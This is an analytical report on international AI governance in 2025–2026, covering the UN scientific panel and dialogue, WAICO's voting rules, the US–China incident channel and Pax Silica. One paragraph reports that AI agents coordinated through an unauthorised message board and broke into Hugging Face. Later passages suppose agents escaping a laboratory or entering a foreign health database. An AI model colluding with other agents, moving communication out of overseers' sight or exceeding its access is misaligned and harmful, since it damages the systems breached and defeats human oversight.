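In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted how many countries had joined seven major initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the seven G7 members had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them developing, had taken part in none.

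The count left out everything the UN had done, including UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which was open to all these countries. It therefore measured exclusion from clubs and regional bodies, not from all AI governance. It also gave a summit statement the same weight as drafting a treaty.

People still quote the figure of 118 excluded countries as if it were current. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) said these countries "remain excluded" from international initiatives. The UN's scientific panel repeated the figure in July, citing the UN's trade and development agency. Most of the 118 countries sent delegations to Geneva that same week.

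If 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of the seven initiatives, 75 had joined at least one. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN dialogue, so even if all 75 attended, at least 88 of the other 118 must have attended too. The minimum could be slightly lower if some delegations came from outside the UN's membership. But sending a delegation to a two-day meeting is a much weaker form of participation than helping to write a convention. No one seems to have repeated the original count with the Paris and New Delhi texts included.

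### How the UN chose 40 scientists

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established both of the UN's new bodies. Diplomats began consultations in January 2025 and had scheduled five readings of the first full draft by mid-May, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

Successive UN drafts increasingly excluded military AI. An early draft (2025) mentioned only that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the two bodies, dealt with the non-military domain. In the next draft, the resolution itself did "not touch" military uses. By the draft of 17 July, the limit applied to all of the two bodies' work, and the Assembly kept that wording. Small states therefore gained a seat in discussions that exclude some of the uses of AI most likely to threaten them.

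The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they are not delegates and don't vote for their governments. The UN chose them in four steps:

1. It ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*.
2. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, explained.
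3. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended 40 names. The resolution told him to consider expertise, discipline, gender, region and governments' nominations, and to take no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.
4. The General Assembly appointed them.

The UN's secretariat and agencies therefore made the important choices, in the second and third steps. Governments could nominate people, but they voted on a single list of forty. This made it equally hard for a powerful state to remove one scientist it disliked and for a weak state to add one.

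The resolution asks for "balanced geographic representation", which is not the same as proportional representation. The table compares the nationalities in the panel's list of members with the seats each UN regional group would have if seats followed its number of states:

| Regional group | UN members | Proportional seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11.2 | 10 |
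| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 6.8 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 29 | 6.0 | 15 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share of members. That is easier to defend if seats should reflect where AI researchers are than if they should reflect who is affected by AI. Even so, a fifth of the members are African, compared with about a tenth of the countries at the Bletchley summit. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

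A member's nationality is also only a rough indication of their experience. The members listed for Iran, Nigeria, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at universities in the United States or Canada. They may know their home countries well, but those countries' governments can't easily draw on their expertise between meetings.

The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the safety report that began at Bletchley.

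### The vote of 117 to 2

The Assembly passed the resolution without a vote in August 2025. According to the UN's record of the meeting, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its priorities, notably capacity-building.

When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's record, 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, so the votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the membership.

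The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the coalition's demand for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair role in shaping AI governance.

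The resolution allows the panel only to summarise research and forbids it to prescribe policy, so the American objection is weak as a description of the panel. It makes more sense as a prediction of the panel's influence, because a scientific body can define a problem in a way that makes regulation seem the natural answer. A government that wants no global rules therefore has reason to resist early.

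Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him separately.

### Who speaks and who drafts in the Global Dialogue

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. On the meeting's website, the UN promises that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". But its call for speakers asked governments to put forward heads of state, ministers or other high-level representatives, so countries that can afford to send one have a better chance of speaking.

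Delegations also had little time to speak. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page allotted two hours to the high-level government segment in Geneva and one hour to other participants. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had 44 seconds. That afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and on bridging AI divides ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

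Only two co-chairs pick the main topics for each dialogue and write its summary. The Assembly's president appoints them, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors of small states. Delegations do not negotiate the summary, so no state can veto a sentence in it, but no state has to act on it.

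The summary can still influence later negotiations. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, must consult governments, take the earlier summary into account and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result feeds into the UN's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A demand in the first summary can therefore reach a text that governments negotiate, unlike one made only in a General Debate speech.

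### The first dialogue, July 2026

Sources differ on how many countries attended in Geneva. Brookings counts all 193 UN members, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. All 193 members could attend, but the lower counts are more plausible for how many did. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth.

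The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the meeting. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The agenda of an "inclusive" process can therefore depend on whose views get more weight. Governments, most of which represent developing countries, move it towards skills and computing, while companies, researchers and campaigners move it towards safety.

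EJIL: Talk! finds no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China five months earlier. A small state reaches a much larger audience when it speaks through a coalition, but the coalition's statement may leave out what that state cares about.

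The co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights, and especially the protection of children, among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The other three were the balance between AI's promise and its wider effects, the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills, and the need for international cooperation. Few governments would object to any of these, but the co-chairs, both from small states, had real influence because they had some freedom to present a disputed subject as an area of agreement.

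The 18-page summary, which appeared on 8 September, is far from the "roadmap" that Camelli and de Mooij had recommended in January, with six annexes including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. De Mooij later explained in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that universal membership gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that every member will accept.

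### What the panel has produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report just before the Geneva meeting, four months after its members first met. The panel finds that the AI divide is in both access to AI and the capacity to influence its development. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma," in which it may be too late to act by the time governments have good evidence of a danger.

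The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. But the report comes close in places, as when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, but it also suits a UN body to say so, and American officials are likely to quote it.

In September the panel followed up with a brief on the misalignment risks of AI agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before breaking into Hugging Face in July. It came out about two months after the break-in, so the panel can work much faster than its annual reporting cycle suggests. Diplomats from countries without a testing institute could read the account just as the General Assembly opened.

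### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and another in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The September 2026 meeting was the first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems. France called it and argued that frontier AI belongs before the Council because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

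Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports three overlapping sets of proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.
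- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models.

The governments disagreed more than the experts did. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, France wanted states to write rules together within the UN and build a global governance mechanism. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia accepted the need for human control of AI but wanted each state to decide on it for itself. It also wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. China called for unity and for giving development and security equal weight.

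Only 15 states sit on the UN Security Council, and three of the four people who briefed it at the meeting ran American companies. The day before the meeting's results were known, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited reports that two Chinese developers would also brief the Council, but Xinhua names neither among the speakers.

Of the UN bodies discussed here, only the Security Council could impose binding obligations on all states. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto there, and the briefing was not meant to produce a decision. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel and the dialogue, which leaves some of the most dangerous uses to a body where most countries have no seat.

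### Changes in agendas, texts and money

Wider participation has most clearly changed agendas. The gap in computing power, skills and access was a secondary concern at Bletchley but one of the four main themes in Geneva, and governments as a group had ranked capacity-building above safety. Part of this change would have happened anyway, since China has promoted capacity-building for its own reasons and India chose the theme of its summit. But developing countries now have regular opportunities to raise the subject without waiting for a sympathetic host.

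The effect on texts is smaller and harder to prove. Resolution 79/325 lists high-performance computing in developing countries, open-source models and closing digital divides among the dialogue's subjects, and reserves one co-chair position in each body for a developing country. These provisions fit what the Group of 77 wanted, but richer states agreed to all of them and gave up little by doing so. The resolution doesn't require developers to do anything new. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract.

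There is very little new money. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including for the travel of delegates from developing countries. The panel's four listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to build capacity in poorer countries, but the panel's July report still described it as a proposal. If developing countries had gained much influence, there would probably be more funding, because they have asked most consistently for money for computing and skills.

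### Can shared evidence help weaker states negotiate?

Critics can point out that neither the summits nor the UN dialogue binds anyone. A country may attend every meeting, find its concerns in every summary, and still have no say over the next frontier model. Preparing for these meetings also takes time that officials could spend writing national rules or negotiating with suppliers.

Defenders reply that the panel gives every government the same assessment at the same time, which helps those that can't produce their own. This argument is strongest where a weak state already has something to bargain with and lacks only information. Suppose a health ministry in the Horn of Africa is buying a translation system for its clinics. The panel's report describes a system that translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "intravenous insecticides".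 The ministry can use this to demand tests in local languages before it pays, and it doesn't need a treaty to do so because it can refuse to buy.

Climate negotiations also offer some support. Small island states used scientific assessments to argue that two degrees of warming was too dangerous for them, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included the aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. They changed the text, but global emissions kept rising. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the findings awkward to deny later. The UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, so the panel can publish quickly, but the US government can easily disown findings it never accepted.

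Evidence is less useful to a state that wants limits on frontier training, because such a state usually has nothing to withhold from the developers. The evidence is also weakest on this subject. The panel writes that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel could give weaker states better information about frontier models only if the companies, or the governments that regulate them, gave it access.

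## Why states set up or move to rival forums

A government that finds the UN's AI dialogue too weak, or a summit's guest list unfair, can argue for changes from inside, leave, take the issue to another body where it has more support, or found a new one. Governments did all four in 2026. The Group of 77 argued for capacity-building inside the UN process, and the United States left two groups on digital policy. France brought the issue of frontier AI to the Security Council, where it has a veto. China and 28 other states founded an organisation in Shanghai.

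### Arguing inside or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two ways customers or members react when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. His definition of voice includes protest and pressure of any kind, so it is broader than the chance to speak before a body decides on a rule. The two reactions can support each other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave, and loyalty keeps people in the organisation long enough to complain.

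But Hirschman also noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. In Nigeria in the 1960s, the state railway gave poor service even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about reliability, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could put up with losing them because the state covered its deficits. Similarly, if the governments most worried about frontier models put their effort into a coalition of their own, the UN dialogue could be left to governments that are content with general statements.

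States also differ in how much damage they do by leaving. The United States can deprive a body of money and of authority over most frontier developers, so other members have to take its complaints seriously. If Barbados stopped attending, it would save some travel costs but lose one of its few chances to be heard, with little effect on the large AI companies. The United States has been able to object without leaving the UN's AI bodies. It voted against the scientific panel in February 2026 and still sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva in July.

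### Moving an issue to a friendlier body

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer described the third option in *Regime Shifting* (2004), a study of intellectual property. In the 1980s, the United States and Europe moved negotiations on the subject from the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries could obstruct them, to the world trade talks, where the two could offer access to their markets in return for agreement. The talks produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, including those on medicines.

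Developing countries and campaign groups then shifted the issue themselves, broadly in three steps:

1. They chose bodies on health, human rights, biodiversity and farming, whose mandates touched on patents and whose members or staff were more sympathetic.
2. They used these bodies to produce reports, guidelines and resolutions that treated patents as a possible obstacle to other goals.
3. They took the results back to the World Trade Organization to support their demands there.

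In 2001 the trade ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. This was a gain for developing countries, but the United States and Europe responded by writing stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements, where a developing country has to negotiate alone. Weaker states can therefore use regime shifting to change a text, but stronger states usually have the resources to shift forums again.

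### Founding a rival

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane use the title term for cases where a dissatisfied coalition turns to one multilateral body to challenge the rules or mission of another. The coalition can move to an existing body, which is called regime shifting, or found a new one. Founding a body is expensive, so it makes most sense when the coalition has failed to reform the old body and can't find a friendlier one. The founders don't have to leave the old body. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power, but they stayed in the older agency.

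China has set up a rival forum before. It founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while the US Congress was holding up the IMF's 2010 voting reform. China took about 26% of the bank's votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, the same month the bank's founding treaty took effect. The bank may have helped persuade Congress, though the timing alone can't prove it.

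### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, about a year after China proposed the organization, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, was among them and warned the Security Council about gatekeeping two months later. Ten of the signatory states were African and twelve were Asian, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The rest included Russia, Brazil and Serbia.

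Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, the ministry's spokesman was citing 38 founding members, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists all 37 states that had signed up to WAICO by August. None of them belongs to the OECD, and India isn't among them. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which now works under the OECD. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are keeping a place in both, as Germany, Denmark and Spain did in energy.

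Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all, to create open and non-discriminatory conditions for cooperation, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal with risks together. Like the two new UN bodies, WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include training, joint research, aligning national rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. It is also meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, which suits China, by far the largest supplier in the group.

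WAICO's Council, which includes all the members, makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chair at its annual session, with regard to geographical balance, but the chair's powers are still undefined. It can also set up working groups and admit observers. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member leaving must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. Because the Council holds one plenary a year, whoever runs the permanent Secretariat will probably have a lot of influence over what reaches the members. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

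The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported, so two more ratifications were needed. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The European Union ratified that convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced, although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified it.

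### A challenge to whom?

WAICO would count as contested multilateralism only if its founders were using it to challenge another body, but they say they want to support the UN. One of WAICO's official functions is to promote convergence with the UN's talks. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative.

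*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, includes interviews with two analysts who expect the organisation (WAICO) to have its main effects in other forums. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China doesn't need WAICO to replace older forums, because it can use the organisation to train officials, set standards and make its state-centred approach seem normal. In his view, the members can then promote that approach in forums that matter more. Helfer saw developing countries do something similar with patents.

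Veronika Blablová of CEIAS is more sceptical. She sees WAICO so far mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it will serve China more by building a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN than by writing principles. Both analysts could be right in time, but Blablová's view fits the present evidence better because WAICO has no known budget or standards yet. If it does become a rival, it will be a bigger threat to the OECD and the Council of Europe than to the UN, because those two bodies' AI texts rest on commitments to human rights and democracy that many WAICO members don't share.

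### How many votes carry a decision

WAICO's members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they have tried everything and still can't agree, they vote, with one vote each. For the 29 original signatories, the rule works like this:

1. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so the quorum is 20.
2. At least two-thirds of the members "present and voting" must be in favour. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so 14 votes carry the decision.

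Magliveras gives the number as 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%. He may have taken two-thirds of two-thirds of 29, which is 12.9, and rounded up only at the end.

In UN practice, a state that abstains doesn't count as voting. If WAICO follows this practice, a proposal passes whenever at least twice as many members vote for it as against it. With 20 members present, a proposal would fail by 13 votes to 7 but pass by 13 to 6 with one abstention. A government that abstains to stay neutral may therefore decide the result. If eight of the 20 abstain, a proposal can pass with eight votes to four.

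Magliveras also warns that WAICO could start work with only three members, so that two would make a quorum and one could make a decision alone. That would happen only if the other state present abstained, because if both voted, they would have to agree.

Without abstentions, the numbers are:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
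|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

On paper, WAICO's voting rules are generous to small states. China has one vote, the same as Lesotho, and no veto, although it kept a veto in the infrastructure bank. If WAICO had 38 members, the 13 African states on SESEC's list could block any decision by voting together. They could also block it by not attending, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of a quorum. The quorum rule could also stall WAICO unintentionally, since its members have small foreign ministries and it may struggle to gather 26 delegations in Shanghai every year.

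### Who pays for WAICO

China's influence is more likely to come from money and technology than from votes. WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may also consider how much each can afford. In the postal union, contributions have traditionally ranged from 50 units in the top class to half a unit for the least developed countries. If WAICO copied this range, the poorest members would pay a hundredth of what the richest pay and have the same vote, whereas in the IMF, countries that contribute more get more votes.

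The organisation can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. But a Council that depends on one donor for its training programmes will find it hard to refuse that donor's companies, whatever the voting rule.

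Members seem to have joined mostly for practical reasons. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI to the first signing, and Togo's minister for digital transformation came two weeks later. Blablová notes that Xi has promised developing countries training and seminars, centres for cooperation with other regions, and an AI weather-warning system. She adds that China may look like the steadier partner after Washington's abrupt policy changes on foreign access to American models.

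That steadiness isn't guaranteed. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that Chinese companies earn very little from models that anyone can download, and may lack the money to keep competing. A ministry that builds its services on free Chinese models therefore takes on a commercial risk as well as a political one. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards by default.

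### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have also created a forum with only themselves in it. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term for it.

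Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement was a single page with few details. It confirmed the incident mechanism and the November dialogue, and added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Xinhua's headline called the new forum an AI dialogue. The difference in names would matter if someone argued that an ordinary hacking agent isn't superintelligent and so needn't be reported. Berkowitz points out that the two governments haven't made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

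The November round seems to have produced no published text. Around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The channel was apparently still unfinished more than six weeks after it was announced. Trump's "joint guardrails" followed on 20 November, but it isn't clear whether they were prepared in the dialogue.

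Other countries gain if the channel between the United States and China works. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory could damage Chinese systems, and a government that mistook the accident for an attack might retaliate through networks that everyone uses. A quick explanation would protect other countries too, and they would not have to wait for 193 governments to negotiate an agreement.

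Other states lose any right to be told about AI incidents. If another American agent entered an Australian health database, the announcements would not oblige the United States to warn Australia. The two powers could also decide between themselves what counts as an AI incident and then present everyone else with a finished definition. Swing states may also lose some bargaining power, because each power will offer less for their support if its relations with its rival improve.

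Nuclear safety suggests how such a channel might widen. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental nuclear detonation. Most other countries had no comparable promise about accidents when the Chernobyl disaster occurred in 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention through the International Atomic Energy Agency that obliges a government to warn the countries an accident may affect. The bilateral promise did not prevent the wider one, but the wider one came 15 years later, after a disaster. Third states could start by asking for less, such as copies of any warning that concerns systems on their territory.

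### Pax Silica

The American government cares more about securing the supply of everything that AI depends on, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and it has a larger group for this. It launched the group, Pax Silica, in Washington in December 2025. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. India joined in February 2026, and Zweifel-Keegan counted 24 signatories by autumn.

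The group began with a non-binding declaration and has no assembly where every member has a vote. A member's influence depends on what it contributes. South Korea can offer memory chips and Japan chemicals and equipment, and either could do real harm by withholding them. The Netherlands was able to attend the first meeting without signing because the others needed its lithography machines whether or not it joined. A country with neither minerals nor factories has little to bargain with and may not even be invited.

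Pax Silica doesn't fit the definition of contested multilateralism well, since its members aren't openly attacking another body's rules, but it may have a larger effect on voice. Control over chips is one of the few ways governments can enforce a rule on AI, and the United States prefers to discuss it with selected suppliers instead of at the UN, where it could be outvoted. As in Hirschman's railway example, the United States loses little if the UN dialogue goes badly, because it gets what it needs elsewhere.

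### Who signed both in Shanghai and the Call for Control

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the September appeal for mandatory testing, which suggests that the world is not dividing into blocs over AI. The table compares the 37 states that had signed in Shanghai by August with the 20 whose leaders backed the Call at its launch, and follows SESEC in placing Russia in Asia.

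| Region | Shanghai agreement | Call for Control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 2 | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia and the Middle East | 16 | 5 | Kazakhstan |
| Europe | 3 | 11 | none |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 0 | none |
| North America and Oceania | 0 | 2 | none |
| Total | 37 | 20 | 3 |

The overlap may have grown slightly. Stanciuc counted 21 countries behind the Call a day after its launch, and the Chinese ministry later counted one more founding member of WAICO. By those counts, the overlap could be at most five countries.

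Three countries signed both texts, which is close to what chance would produce. Twenty countries drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would include about four of the 37 that signed in Shanghai. The division is sharp only in Europe, where 14 states signed one text or the other and none signed both. Of the nine non-European countries behind the Call, a third had also signed in Shanghai, compared with roughly a quarter of all non-European states. Both African countries that backed the Call had already signed in Shanghai. These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that joining the Chinese organisation discouraged governments from asking for controls on frontier models.

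Kazakhstan is the most deliberate case of a state backing both initiatives. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI, and backed the Call two months later. Six post-Soviet states were among the first 29 signatories in Shanghai, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of the region's communications authorities. Of the six, only Kazakhstan backed the Call at its launch. Kazakhstan's governments have long tried to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the West at once, and two signatures that required almost nothing of the country fit this policy.

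The two texts are also compatible so far, because one is mainly about access to AI and the other about testing the most capable models. They would conflict if mandatory tests delayed a Chinese open-weight model. South Africa would then have to choose between them, and its choice would show its preference more clearly than either signature does. Six governments backed the Paris declaration on AI safety in November, which the Prime Minister of Canada published. None of them is on SESEC's list, so the group closest to putting tests into practice has no WAICO members.

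### Do many forums help weaker states?

There is a good case that rival forums give weaker states more influence. Swing states can already play China and the United States off against each other, and members of a forum that China founded can also hold it to its promises. The Next Web reported that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", and China has to deliver something to keep that reputation. A second forum also gives a delegation somewhere to take a proposal that the first one has shelved. The developing countries Helfer describes would probably not have got their declaration on medicines if the World Trade Organization had been the only place to discuss patents.

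The legal scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued the opposite in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007). In their view, powerful states benefit when international law is split among many narrow agreements, because weaker states then find it harder to form lasting coalitions and to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2009) added that overlapping rules favour whoever can afford the lawyers and experts to navigate them. In AI, a mineral producer might want to trade ore for computing power. It can't do so in the UN dialogue, where neither is on offer. Pax Silica deals with both, but its founders chose whom to invite.

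Taking part in several forums can use up most of a small ministry's staff time. Kenya takes part in the UN dialogue, the summits, the international network of AI safety institutes and WAICO, and supports the Call. If following each of these five properly took 60 working days a year, for reading drafts, consulting other ministries and travelling, all five would take 300 days. At about 220 working days per official, that would be 7% of the time available to a ministry with 20 officials working on AI, and 68% for a ministry with two. A ministry with only one such official would not have enough working days to follow all five properly.

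Coalitions can spread this cost. The 13 African signatories could share a small team in Shanghai to read the Council's papers, which would be worthwhile because together they have enough votes to block a decision. But the team would need a common position to work from, and African governments don't have one on frontier risk.

Whether a country does better with several forums than with one depends on what its government wants. A country that mainly wants access to models, training and equipment should do better with several, because rival suppliers can compete to provide them, as long as it has the staff to compare the offers. More forums may not help a small state that wants limits on frontier AI. It can raise that demand in all of them, but the two governments able to impose most of the limits can still discuss them in a separate forum that excludes everyone else.

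## The changing voice of companies, experts and civil society

The United States and China can discuss limits on frontier AI without other governments, but any limits would have to be applied inside the companies that build it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safeguards with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Six weeks later, AI companies signed a declaration in Paris alongside heads of government. Scientists and campaign groups also take part in more meetings than they did in 2023, but mostly to advise or comment.

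### Where company power comes from

Companies own nearly all frontier models and most of the compute behind them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025, though some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. By comparison, the UN's regular budget is less than $4 billion a year.

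This ownership lets a few firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it, as Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). Chesterman adds that states still have strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. The US government used such powers in June 2026, when two leading models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A company's power abroad therefore depends partly on what its home government allows.

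Companies also know things that regulators don't. A government can test a released model, but usually only the developer can see how the next one behaves during training. This matters most when a company's own claims are the reason for a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Most governments had no independent way to check this.

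Lobbying can give a company a voice in forums where it has no seat. If domestic groups shape a state's preferences, as Moravcsik argues, a company that persuades its own government gains an ally in every forum that government attends. When France tried to soften the EU's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. In July 2025 the United States dropped a three-month-old block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Neither case proves that lobbying decided the outcome, because France wanted a national AI champion anyway and the United States was in trade talks with China.

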